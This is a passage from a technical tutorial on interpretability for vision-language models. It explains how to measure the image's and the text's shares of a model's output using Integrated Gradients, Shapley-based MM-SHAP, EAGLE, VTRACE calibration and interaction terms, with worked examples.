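Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, faced the same choice when they used IG to study which brain regions carry information about an image. They considered reporting the maximum score in each region, since a few neurons might carry all of the region's information, but decided that the maximum would be too sensitive to outliers in noisy recordings. They used plain sums instead, so each region's score is the sum of the scores of its parts.

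Cleaning up extreme scores can do more damage than choosing the wrong average. Xiang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision Language Models*, use a version of IG to decide which tokens deserve the most care when they compress a model. They found that a few extreme scores dominated, so they clip every score to a range based on the quartiles:

$$\big[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),\;\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)\,\big]$$

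Then they divide by the sum, so the scores add up to one. Clipping is reasonable for compression, but it would badly distort a modality comparison. In the worked example, the quartiles are −0.01 and +0.01, so scores are clipped to the range from −0.04 to +0.04. All the image scores already lie within it, but the eight strongest words drop from 0.2 to 0.04 each, and the four negative ones change from −0.05 to −0.04. The text total falls from 1.40 to 0.16, and the image's share rises from 30% to 79%. This happens because nearly all the tokens come from the image, so the image scores determine the clipping range.

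The same study gives some indirect evidence that individual token scores can be less reliable than totals. Xiang and colleagues compressed the model InternVL2-8B using either one weight per modality or one weight per token, and tested it on questions about photographs from VizWiz. With weights based on ordinary gradients, accuracy was 57.36% with one weight per modality and 55.78% with one per token. When they based the weights on the effect of disturbing the tokens, accuracy was 56.81% with one per modality and 57.72% with one per token, so token-level detail helped only when the token scores were good.

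### Negative totals

Signed sums have their own drawback, because a modality's total can be negative. In the traffic-light example, the text contributed 4 to the log-probability of "green" and the image −3, for a sum of 1, so their shares would be 400% and −300%. Shares also become unstable when the target score hardly differs between the baseline and the input, because the analyst is dividing by a number close to zero. In such cases it is better to report the totals.

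A modality with a negative total can still help the model. Lelièvre and Chen trained a network to predict the contrast of an image from a viewer's brain activity. The brain's first visual area, V1, had a strongly positive total, while the next areas, V2 and V3, had negative ones. They attribute this to V2 and V3 correcting overestimates from V1. Similarly, the image in the traffic-light example keeps the model from answering "green" when the light is red.

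A total near zero can also result from strong positive and negative evidence that cancels out. If one part of a photograph raises the score for "abusive" by 1.5 and another part lowers it by 1.5, the signed total is 0, but a moderator would want to know about both parts. The analyst can show both by reporting positive and negative scores separately. In the worked example, these are +3.18 and −2.58 for the image and +1.60 and −0.20 for the text. Like absolute sums, these figures depend on the size of the pieces, so the analyst should report the number of tokens with them.

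*GrAInS* provides evidence that the signs of the scores are meaningful. It tested them on two text models with questions that invite false answers. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores strengthened the models' preference for the better answer, while removing those with the most positive scores weakened it. Ranking tokens by absolute score would have put both groups at the top, despite their opposite effects.

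### Averages over many cases

A modality's share for a whole dataset can be computed by averaging its shares across posts or by adding up the contributions first. Suppose the image contributes 0.5 out of 1.0 for one post and 0.5 out of 10 for another. The image shares are 50% and 5%, which average 27.5%. Adding up the contributions first gives the image 1.0 out of 11, or 9%. The average weights every post equally, while the pooled share gives more weight to posts where the target score changed a lot.

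Rankings of modalities can affect real decisions. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-modal fusion model with enhanced feature representation*, predicted whether chronic kidney disease would get worse over three years in 259 patients. They used clinical records, urine proteins, urine metabolites and microscope images of kidney biopsies. They applied IG to each patient and compared the modalities. The images always came last, while the order of the other three differed between patients who got worse and those who didn't. They concluded that doctors could use fewer biopsies, which would spare patients the harm of the procedure.

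The paper's main text doesn't specify how the scores within each modality were combined, and the worked example shows that this choice can reverse a ranking. But the paper's other results support its ranking. The full model had an AUC (the probability that it ranks a patient who got worse above one who didn't) of 0.887. The AUC was 0.875 without the images, and between 0.853 and 0.864 when one of the other modalities was left out instead.

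Even so, the conclusion about biopsies needs more evidence. The clinical records included the pathologic diagnosis, which usually comes from a biopsy. If doctors stopped taking biopsies, the model could lose some of its clinical data as well as the images.

### Heatmaps with separate scales

Most readers see attributions as heatmaps, with colored patches for the image and colored words for the text. Software often scales each map by its own maximum to make the pattern easy to see. The scaled maps can't be compared between modalities, because the scaling multiplies the image and text scores by different numbers.

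In the worked example, the largest image score is 0.01 and the largest text score is 0.2. Dividing each modality's scores by its own maximum multiplies the image scores by 100 and the text scores by 5. A patch with a score of 0.01 then gets the same color as a word with a score of 0.2. Since every patch scores +0.01 or −0.01, the whole image appears at full color intensity, and it would look the same if all the image scores were a thousand times smaller.

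Min-max scaling, which maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, also moves the zero point. An image score of zero would become 0.5 and a text score of zero would become 0.2, so the same color would mean "no effect" in one map and something else in the other. *GrAInS* clips the extreme values of each image and then uses min-max scaling to make its heatmaps. That makes sense for showing which objects in an image matter, but the brightness of such a map doesn't show how much the image contributed compared with the words.

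*Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses a better scale, dividing the size of each token's score by the sum over all image and text tokens, so a patch and a word with equal scores get the same color. But in the worked example, a common scale would make every patch 20 times fainter than the strongest words, and readers might not see the patches. The analyst can fix this by printing the modality totals next to the maps ("image +0.60, text +1.40"), or by using two scales and labeling both.

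### One word with four images

A case study in *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses a modality share. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rated how concrete the word "nature" is on a scale from 1 to 5. Human raters had rated it 2.92 on average. The model received the same prompt each time, paired with a white image, random noise, a photograph from ImageNet or one from Wikimedia Commons.

The attribution worked as follows:

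1. The target score was the logit of the token that the model was about to write, which was its rating.
2. The baseline was the structure-preserving one described earlier.
3. IG ran with eight steps at the first block of the language model.
4. The signed values for each token's dimensions gave the token score $\mathrm{IG}_t$.
5. The modality figures were sums of absolute token scores:

$$A_{\text{modality}} = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{modality}} |\mathrm{IG}_t|$$

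| Image | Image share | Model's rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.2% | 3 | 0.08 |
| Noise | 4.5% | 3 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet photograph | 7.8% | 5 | 2.08 |
| Wikimedia photograph | 9.9% | 5 | 2.08 |

The image share was higher in the two cases where the model's rating was far off. This is weak evidence that the photographs misled the model, because it comes from one word, one model and one wording of the prompt.

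The IG target also changed, from the logit of "3" with the white image and the noise to the logit of "5" with the photographs. The rise from 4.5% to 7.8% could therefore reflect the change of target as well as the change of image. An analyst could avoid this by using the same target in all four cases, such as the log-probability of "5" minus that of "3".

Because the shares are calculated from absolute sums, a share of 9.9% does not mean that the photograph supplied 9.9% of the change in the logit. If the absolute sums are 9.9 for the image and 90.1 for the text, the image's signed total could be anywhere between −9.9 and +9.9, so the photograph might have lowered the logit of "5". Qwen2.5-VL also makes more tokens from larger images, and absolute sums tend to grow with the number of tokens, so a fair comparison needs four images of the same size. Eight steps may also be too few for accurate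 totals, and the error could well differ between the four images.

The broader experiments in *Real Images, Worse Judgments* provide much stronger evidence that photographs influence the ratings. In one, 50 people and several models rated from 1 to 7 how easily 500 words bring an image to mind. The words came with either a white image or a photograph. Three annotators judged how well each photograph matched its word. The table shows how much higher the average rating was with the photograph.

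| Match between photograph and word | People | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated or misleading | +0.05 | +0.44 |
| Weak or ambiguous | +0.38 | +0.87 |
| Clear | +0.51 | +1.33 |

Unrelated photographs hardly affected people but clearly raised the model's ratings. This comparison measures the photograph's effect directly and doesn't depend on a baseline, a path or an aggregation rule. IG could also show which parts of the photograph caused the effect, but the analyst would need the signed scores.

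### Balancing the number of tokens

Because image tokens usually outnumber text tokens, one option is to give both modalities equal weight. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* for a different task, finding which training examples shaped a model's output. Their method breaks down each example's influence into internal features of the model and adds up contributions over all positions in the sequence. Image tokens made up about 78% of these positions for chest X-rays and 93% for VizWiz photographs with captions.

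They first balanced the tokens in the curvature estimate, which describes how the training loss responds to changes in the model's parameters. To test the result, they removed the 200 features the method ranked highest and measured how much the quality of the model's captions dropped. A larger drop means the method found features that matter more.

| Degree of balancing | Drop in caption score |
|---|---|
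| None | 91.3% |
| 25% | 90.4% |
| 50% | 85.6% |
| 75% | 80.4% |
| Full | 77.8% |

The more Yao and colleagues balanced the tokens, the worse the method became. They then tried giving the image and text parts of the gradient equal size at a later stage. This made almost no difference. Over 60 test examples, the rankings with and without balancing had a correlation of 0.994, and the most influential training example was the same every time. They explain that image and text tokens activate many of the same features in similar proportions, so there is no separate image part to reduce.

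This result doesn't carry over directly to modality shares. Training-data attribution combines the image and text contributions into a single score for each training example or feature, then tests whether the highest-ranked features matter. A modality comparison instead measures how the total contribution is divided between image and text, so giving the two equal total weight would set the image's share to 50% for every input.

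Both cases suggest that an unequal number of tokens is not a bias in itself. Signed totals need no correction for it, because they don't depend on the number of tokens. A better reason to rescale them would be that they don't match the measured effect of removing each modality.

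## Calibrating the shares by removing a whole modality

An analyst can measure the effect of removing a modality without gradients. For an image, the analyst masks it, scores the same answer again and records the drop in log-probability. If the drops disagree with the totals from an attribution method, the analyst can calibrate the token scores by rescaling them to match the drops. The separate drops for image and text rarely add up to the drop from removing both, so the analyst can use Shapley values to divide the joint drop between them.

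### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, made every text token and every image patch a player. They replaced absent words with a mask token and set the pixels of absent patches to zero. A caption and its picture had about 40 players on average, which is too many to try all combinations, so they ran the model on a random sample of $2p + 1$ combinations for $p$ players, or about 80. The share of the text is then

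$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|},$$

where $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value of token $j$. The formula extends to any number of modalities, including sound. It uses absolute values because the aim was to count every active token, whichever way it pushed the output.

Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that sampling errors average out over a dataset holds for signed scores but not for their absolute values, whose errors don't cancel. If the errors are about equally large for words and patches, they pull each modality's share toward its proportion of the input units.

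The measure was meant to replace the drop in accuracy after removing a modality, which can be misleading. If a model answers a question wrongly both with and without the picture, its accuracy doesn't change, even if the wrong answer came from misreading the picture. Shapley values of the output probability don't depend on whether the answer is right.

The study covered three older kinds of model that judge how well a caption fits a picture. On VALSE, a benchmark in which some captions contain a small error, the average text share for correct captions was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF. LXMERT therefore leaned toward the image and ALBEF toward the text, while CLIP was nearly balanced. The balance also depended on the input. On COCO pictures, LXMERT's text share was 35.5% with the correct caption and 62.8% with a random one.

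### Extending MM-SHAP to written answers

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the measure to models that generate text. Each input token $j$ then has a separate Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ for every output token $t$. They turn these values into ratios and average them over the $T$ output tokens:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \phi_j = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} r_j^t$$

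The modality shares come from the absolute values of these averages, as before.

The ratios give every output token the same weight, even one that hardly depends on the input. Suppose an answer has two tokens, an informative word and a filler word. For the informative word, the image scores 0.6 and the text 0.2. For the filler word, the image scores 0 and the text 0.01. The image shares are 75% and 0%, which average 37.5%. Adding up the scores before dividing would give the image 0.6 out of 0.81, or 74%. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that they can't show averaging to be better than other options.

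The table shows the text shares (in %) for four models with 7 billion parameters each, tested on 100 questions about photographs from the VQA dataset.

| Model | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Explanation before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 |

All four models relied mainly on text for their answers. They relied somewhat more on the photograph for their explanations than for their answers, though the difference was only two points for mPLUG-Owl3. The text includes the wording of the prompt, so part of its share probably reflects instructions that make any suitable answer more likely. The shares don't measure how much of that text was evidence about the photograph.

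### Why the number of patches matters

In both studies, Parcalabescu and Frank cut the picture into more patches when the text was longer, to keep the two sequences similar in length. Most pictures had 16 patches in the 2022 study and 36 in the 2024 study.

This choice affects the result because a modality's Shapley total can depend on how many players it has, even with signed sums. Suppose the target score is 1 when every token is present and 0 otherwise. All $n$ tokens are equally necessary, so each gets $1/n$. With 12 words, the image gets 36/48, or 75%, if it is split into 36 patches, but only 25% if it is split into 4. If the whole image is one player and the whole text another, each gets 50%.

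Dividing the same input into more pieces can change a modality's Shapley total, but it doesn't change its IG total. The simplest solution is to compute Shapley values with each whole modality as one player.

### EAGLE

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, object to comparing the full picture with no picture. As parts of a picture appear, the probability of a word can rise and then fall again, so it may end where it started even though the picture has a strong effect. Their method, EAGLE, uses the probabilities along the way:

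1. Divide the picture into regions, such as 64.
2. Choose the region that does most to make the selected words probable when it is visible and improbable when it is missing from the full picture.
3. Keep adding regions by the same rule until all of them are in order.
4. For each word, compute an influence score from its probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, where $p_r$ is the probability with the first $r$ regions visible:

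$$I = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \Big(p_r - \min_{j} p_j\Big)$$

Suppose a word has a probability of 0.3 without the picture, then 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 as four regions appear one by one. Comparing only the first and last probabilities suggests the picture has no effect, but the influence score adds up the differences from the no-picture probability, giving 0 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.9. A word whose probability stays at 0.3 scores 0.

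The formula starts with the first region, so it misses any change in probability between the empty picture and that region. If the first region raises a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the others leave it there, the influence score is 0, the same as for a word that doesn't depend on the picture. This may be rare with 64 small regions, but the search puts the most useful region first, which makes it more likely.

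Chen and colleagues interpret a high score as reliance on perceptual evidence and a low one as reliance on language priors. Language priors are broader than the text modality, because they include what the model learned in training about which words tend to follow which, as well as the words of the prompt. So the moderator could not tell from a low score whether the caption of the tumbleweed post mattered.

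EAGLE ranked image regions well. On captions, its insertion scores were on average 20.0% better than those of competing methods, and its deletion scores were 13.4% better. This advantage is partly expected, because EAGLE's search directly optimizes the probabilities that these tests measure. EAGLE is also slow, taking 177 to 804 seconds per example, compared with 12 to 63 seconds for the two competing methods in the same comparison.

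Chen and colleagues also used EAGLE to correct errors about whether an object was in a picture. Removing no more than 10% of the regions fixed 74% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model, and no other method fixed more than 42%. In one case, the region responsible contained a surfboard that LLaVA-1.5 had taken for a snowboard. But the search used the correct answer as its target, and a reviewer often wouldn't know that answer.

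### How VTRACE scores tokens

Yuan and colleagues propose VTRACE, which combines token scores with a calibration step that masks whole modalities. VTRACE computes the token scores from attention updates, the vectors that attention adds at each position, rather than from gradients, so only the calibration step carries over to IG. However, the way VTRACE computes its scores helps explain why it needs calibration.

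At each layer, a token $j$ receives a vector $f_i$ from every earlier token $i$, weighted by attention. VTRACE first centers these vectors by subtracting the average for the sender's modality $M(i)$:

$$\tilde f_i = f_i - \frac{1}{|M(i)|} \sum_{k \in M(i)} f_k$$

It then measures how far the centered vector points in the direction of $\Delta_j$, the whole update that token $j$ receives. The direct score from $i$ to $j$ is the average over $L$ layers:

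$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\big[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)} \langle \tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)}, \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \rangle\big]_+}{\lVert \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight, $h$ runs over the attention heads, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with 0.

Suppose two words send the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the whole update is (8, 6). If we ignore the attention weights, the words score 8.6 and 7.4 without centering. Subtracting their average of (10, 0) changes the scores to 0.6 and 0, which makes it much clearer which word matters. But centering also removes whatever the tokens have in common. If every patch of a snowy landscape sent the same vector, the picture would score zero, even if the snow mattered a lot.

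The direct scores also miss evidence that passes through the model's reasoning. They ranked the patch with the officer's cap 164th. Following only the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and VTRACE raised it to 2nd by adding up all the paths, including those through the words "wearing" and "badge".

To do this, VTRACE divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\widehat W$. The entries of $\widehat W^2$ add up all two-step paths between two tokens, those of $\widehat W^3$ all three-step paths, and so on. Since a token can affect only later ones, no path in a sequence of $T$ tokens has more than $T - 1$ steps. The sum therefore ends, and it has a closed form:

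$$R = \widehat W + \widehat W^2 + \dots + \widehat W^{T-1} = (I - \widehat W)^{-1} - I$$

Multiplying $I + \widehat W + \dots + \widehat W^{T-1}$ by $I - \widehat W$ cancels every term except $I$. If the picture's direct score is 0.1 to the answer and 0.5 to the word "badge", and the score from "badge" to the answer is 1, the picture's total path score to the answer is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6.

Counting longer paths increased the image's share of the credit for the answer from 0.7% with direct scores to 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all paths.

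The score of a token $r$ combines the paths that reach it with those that lead on from it to the words under explanation:

$$u_r = (1 + \mathrm{In}_r)\,\mathrm{Out}_r$$

$\mathrm{In}_r$ is the sum of path scores from earlier tokens to $r$, and $\mathrm{Out}_r$ is the sum from $r$ to the selected words. A path from an image patch through a question word to the answer therefore raises the scores of both the patch and the word. This favors the text when the image comes first, as it did in the experiments. Unlike IG totals, the raw totals have no fixed relation to the change in the output.

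### Calibration with two players

VTRACE next measures how much the log-probability of the fixed response $y$ drops when padding embeddings replace the image tokens, the text tokens or both:

$$D_S = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x \text{ with } S \text{ masked})$$

With the picture and the text as the only two players, the exact Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_{\text{image}} + D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{text}}), \qquad \phi_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_{\text{text}} + D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{image}}).$$

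Suppose the log-probability drops by 3 with the image masked, by 4 with the text masked and by 5 with both masked. Starting from the fully masked input, adding the image raises the log-probability by 1 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added after the text. The image's value is the average of the two, which is 2. The text's value, computed the same way, is 3, so the image share is $s = 2/(2+3) = 40\%$.

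VTRACE then multiplies all the image scores by one factor and leaves the text scores alone:

$$\lambda = \frac{s}{1 - s} \cdot \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} u_j}{\sum_{\text{image}} u_i}$$

If the raw totals are 2 for the image and 18 for the text, then $\lambda = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \cdot \frac{18}{2} = 6$. The image total rises to 12, which is 40% of the new sum of 30. The patches stay in the same order relative to each other but move up in the joint ranking of patches and words.

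Masking both modalities together is essential when either one would be enough by itself. Masking only the picture or only the text might then cause no drop, while masking both causes a drop of 5. The separate removals would make both modalities look unimportant, but each has a Shapley value of 2.5.

### Using the calibration with IG

If the masked input is also the IG baseline, and the target score is the log-probability of the same answer, the IG totals already add up to $D_{\text{both}}$. To preserve this sum, the analyst has to multiply the image scores by $\phi_{\text{image}} / A_{\text{image}}$ and the text scores by $\phi_{\text{text}} / A_{\text{text}}$.

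This calibration can correct the distortion from unequal embedding norms. In the earlier example with $F = c + 2pc$ and the norms of Qwen2.5-VL, IG on a path from zero gave 0.03 to the picture and 2.97 to the caption. The Shapley values are 1 for the picture and 2 for the caption, so calibration raises the picture's share from 1% to a third. Averaging IG over an image-first and a text-first path would give the same totals without rescaling, but it needs more gradient computations.

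Rescaling is riskier for IG than for VTRACE, whose scores are never negative. Suppose the positive image scores sum to 1.51 and the negative ones to −1.49, for a total of 0.02. If the Shapley value of the image is 1.2, calibration multiplies every image score by 60, and the two sums become 90.6 and −89.4. If the total were −0.02, the factor would be −60 and every patch's score would change sign. In such cases it is safer to report the Shapley values for the modalities and leave the token scores unscaled.

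The analyst should also run the completeness check before calibrating, because rescaling would hide an error caused by too few integration steps without correcting the scores of individual patches.

### Results on six benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other attribution methods, none of them IG, on six visual reasoning benchmarks. They used Qwen3-VL-8B and ranked image and text tokens together. The table compares VTRACE with the best of the other methods on each benchmark. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

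| Benchmark | Insertion: best other | Insertion: VTRACE | Deletion: best other | Deletion: VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.204 | 0.180 |
| MathVista | 0.574 | 0.647 | 0.241 | 0.178 |
| MMMU | 0.629 | 0.660 | 0.178 | 0.159 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.584 | 0.619 | 0.212 | 0.181 |
| MathVerse | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.255 | 0.207 |

On average, VTRACE raised the insertion score by 7.1% and lowered the deletion score by 18.0%. It led for both correct and incorrect answers, and it took about a quarter of a second to attribute a whole response. On other models it did not always lead. With InternVL3.5-2B on MMStar, for example, a method called HETA had a joint insertion score of 0.714, against 0.707 for VTRACE.

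Yuan and colleagues then left out one part of VTRACE at a time:

| Version | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without calibration | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| Without centering | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without multi-step paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |

Calibration made little difference to insertion, and most of the method's success came from tracing evidence through the reasoning. This is disappointing for an analyst using IG, because the tracing doesn't carry over to IG.

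However, these tests use only the ranking, so they can undervalue a change in the image share, such as the one from 10% to 40% in the worked example. The ranking can also improve. In the case of the two dogs, VTRACE placed seven image patches among the ten highest-scoring tokens, while two other methods placed none.

Yuan and colleagues also used the MAS metric, which penalizes a method when the proportion of the total score removed or restored doesn't match the change in the response. On this metric, VTRACE improved joint insertion by 18.4% and joint deletion by 29.6%, compared with 9.9% and 7.7% when only image tokens counted. We would expect larger gains in the joint test if calibration makes the sizes of the scores more accurate, but the comparison of versions covers only the ranking metric, so it can't confirm this explanation.

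### Where calibration can fail

Shapley values can be negative, just as IG totals can, and percentage shares are then meaningless. Suppose a model classifies a post as abusive because of its caption, although the image suggests otherwise, and masking the image raises the log-probability of that answer by 1 (a drop of −1). If masking the text lowers it by 4 and masking both lowers it by 2, the Shapley values are −1.5 for the image and 3.5 for the text, and the image's share is −75%.

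VTRACE skips calibration if either Shapley value or either raw total is zero or negative, so the shares can jump when a Shapley value crosses zero. With raw totals of 2 for the image and 18 for the text, a tiny positive Shapley value for the image shrinks its share almost to zero, while a tiny negative one leaves it at 10%. The method also reverts to uncalibrated scores when the image and text conflict, and a moderator might particularly want to understand those cases.

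Another weakness of masking is that models don't normally receive padding embeddings where image tokens belong, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input and not from lost evidence. If this effect raised the drop for the image from 3 to 4 in the worked example, and the other drops stayed the same, both values would be 2.5. The image share would rise from 40% to 50% and the factor $\lambda$ from 6 to 9. An analyst can check for this effect by repeating the measurement with a black or blurred picture.

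The analyst should also measure the drops in the masked runs on the same target score as the IG attribution. VTRACE measures the drop for the whole response, even when the analyst wants to explain only the final answer. If the response describes a photograph in fifty words before giving a one-word verdict, the description can account for most of the drop and inflate the image's share of the verdict.

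If a model correctly judges that a caption doesn't match a picture, it may give the same answer when the caption, the picture or both are missing, as Parcalabescu and Frank pointed out when discussing accuracy. All three drops could then be close to zero, leaving almost nothing to divide between the modalities. The share would be meaningless even though the model had compared the caption with the picture.

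The evaluation is also partly circular, because masking both calibrates and tests VTRACE. Calibration replaces image and text tokens with padding, while the tests blur parts of the picture and use padding only for the text. But both measure the probability of the same fixed response after removing input, so an error that affects all such measurements could raise the test scores without making the attribution more faithful. The small gain from 0.602 to 0.610 is therefore weak evidence for calibration. The factor $\lambda$ guarantees that the calibrated shares match the masking results, so that match is not evidence for calibration either.

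## Interactions between image and text

IG and Shapley values both divide the joint effect of a picture and a caption between the two, so their shares hide how much of the effect needed both. An analyst can measure that part with four runs of the model. Let $v$ be the image and $t$ the text, and let a prime mark the baseline. The cross-modal interaction is

$$I = F(v,t) - F(v',t) - F(v,t') + F(v',t') .$$

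The first two terms measure the effect of the picture with the caption present, and the last two subtract its effect with the caption absent. The result is how much the caption changes the effect of the picture, which equals how much the picture changes the effect of the caption. Yuan and colleagues use the same four outputs for their two-player calibration. The interaction in terms of their drops is $D_{\text{image}} + D_{\text{text}} - D_{\text{both}}$, so drops of 3, 4 and 5 give an interaction of 2.

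An interaction is positive when the picture and the caption together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as in the tumbleweed post. A negative interaction commonly arises when either modality is enough by itself, so the second adds little, or when one cancels the other, as when a photograph of a chessboard makes the caption "I destroyed him" harmless.

### Why single-token scores can't show it

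As the first section showed, IG gives the same totals for $v + t$ and $2vt$, although only the second contains an interaction. No other way of assigning one score to the image and one to the text would solve this. A fixed image score implies that adding the image changes the output by the same amount with or without the text. The two scores can therefore match the outputs for all four combinations (neither input, image only, text only and both) only if the interaction is zero.

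The table adds two target scores to that pair. Both strengths are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input.

| Target score | IG: image | IG: text | Effect of image alone | Effect of text alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v + t$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $2vt$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $v + t - vt$ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $v + t - 2vt$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The last row is a version of an example from *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020). The output is high only when exactly one input is on. IG gives both inputs a score of zero when both are on, as it does when both are off. In every row, the last three columns add up to the change in the output, so an analyst can report them instead of two totals and still preserve completeness.

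### The target and the baseline matter here too

Changing the scale of the target score can make an interaction appear or vanish, even though the model stays the same. Suppose the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" is $-4 + 3v + 3t$. On this scale, the interaction is zero. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "yes" is 0.02 with neither modality, 0.27 with one and 0.88 with both, so the interaction in probabilities is 0.88 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.36. For a yes-or-no verdict, the difference in log-probabilities is usually the better choice, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, which alone creates interactions.

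The baseline similarly affects the measured interaction. In the earlier example with $F = c + 2pc$, the interaction is 2. If the black image is not quite neutral and leaves the picture's strength at 0.5 instead of 0, the measured interaction falls to 1.

### How IG divides an interaction

In the example $F = v\,t^2$, the image strength $v$ and the text strength $t$ each go from 0 to 1. The output is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so the whole effect is interaction. On the straight path, both strengths equal $\alpha$. The gradient for the image is $t^2 = \alpha^2$, which averages ⅓, and the gradient for the text is $2vt = 2\alpha^2$, which averages ⅔.

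Shapley values use only the four outputs and assign ½ each to the image and the text. If the path fades the image in first, the output stays at 0 until the text arrives, so the text receives all of the attribution. All three attributions satisfy completeness.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, give the general rule for monomials, which are products of powers. If $F = (v - v')^a\,(t - t')^b$, then

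$$A_{\text{image}} = \frac{a}{a+b}\,F(v,t), \qquad A_{\text{text}} = \frac{b}{a+b}\,F(v,t).$$

The rule holds because both differences grow in proportion to $\alpha$ along the path. The image's gradient times its distance is therefore $a\,\alpha^{a+b-1}F(v,t)$, and the integral of $\alpha^{a+b-1}$ from 0 to 1 is $1/(a+b)$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example $x_1^{100}x_2$, with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 2. IG attributes 100/101 of the output to $x_1$, while Shapley values attribute half to each input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split unsophisticated because it ignores how differently the two inputs enter the function. They also prove that, for functions with a convergent Taylor series, IG is the only method that divides each product of inputs in proportion to the exponents, satisfies linearity and passes a continuity condition.

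IG credits terms that involve only the image to the image, and terms that involve only the text to the text. It splits mixed terms between the two in proportion to their exponents. Exponents add up over tokens, so if the target score is the product of the strengths of nine patches and one word, the image gets 90% of it. Treating the image as a single input of strength $v$ doesn't change this, because the score is then $v^9 t$, where $t$ is the strength of the word. IG therefore gives a larger share of the mixed terms to the modality whose evidence depends on more parts being present at once.

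The exponents also describe how the model responds to half-faded inputs, which its users never send. In the example with $x_1^{100}$, intermediate values could be real quantities, such as a half-sized order in a cost-sharing problem, but half of a caption's embedding has no such meaning. Interpolating in pixels instead of image tokens can also change the exponent and move the image's share from 50% to 67%, as in the earlier example with $p^2c$. The argument for IG's uneven split is therefore weak when the question is whether a modality is present or absent. Reporting the interaction as a separate number avoids choosing a split.

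### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues extend IG to pairs of inputs by applying it to itself. The IG score of input $i$ is a function of the whole input, so IG can divide that score among all the inputs. For two different inputs $i$ and $j$, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

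The second derivative measures how the gradient for one input changes as the other input changes. A matrix of such derivatives is a Hessian, hence the name Integrated Hessians. The main effect of $i$ is whatever remains of its IG score:

$$\Gamma_{ii} = \mathrm{IG}_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\Gamma_{ij}$$

In one example, a DistilBERT classifier rated the sentence "this movie was not bad" positive with 98.2% confidence, and Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network rated the sentence negative, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

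Surprisingly, the method assigns main effects to both inputs of the pure interaction $F = vt$, although neither has any effect without the other. The second derivative is 1 everywhere and the integral of $\alpha\beta$ is ¼, so counting the pair in both orders gives an interaction of ½. Each input has an IG score of ½, which leaves it a main effect of ¼. For $vt^2$, the interaction is 4/9 and the main effects are 1/9 for the image and 4/9 for the text.

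This is consistent with the definition. The image's IG score for $F = vt$ is $vt/2$, which depends on both inputs, so applying IG again splits it evenly between them. The main effect of ¼ is the part of the image's score that comes from varying the image along the path, rather than the effect of the image alone.

But a moderator would wrongly take a main effect to mean that the tumbleweed picture is suspicious without its caption. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat the result as a fault. Under their "baseline test", a method should attribute a pure interaction between two inputs only to that pair. Their corrected version computes the separate effects and pairwise interactions directly from the model's outputs, and uses Integrated Hessians only for interactions among three or more inputs. With one picture and one caption as the only inputs, there are no such interactions, so the corrected method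 needs only the four runs.

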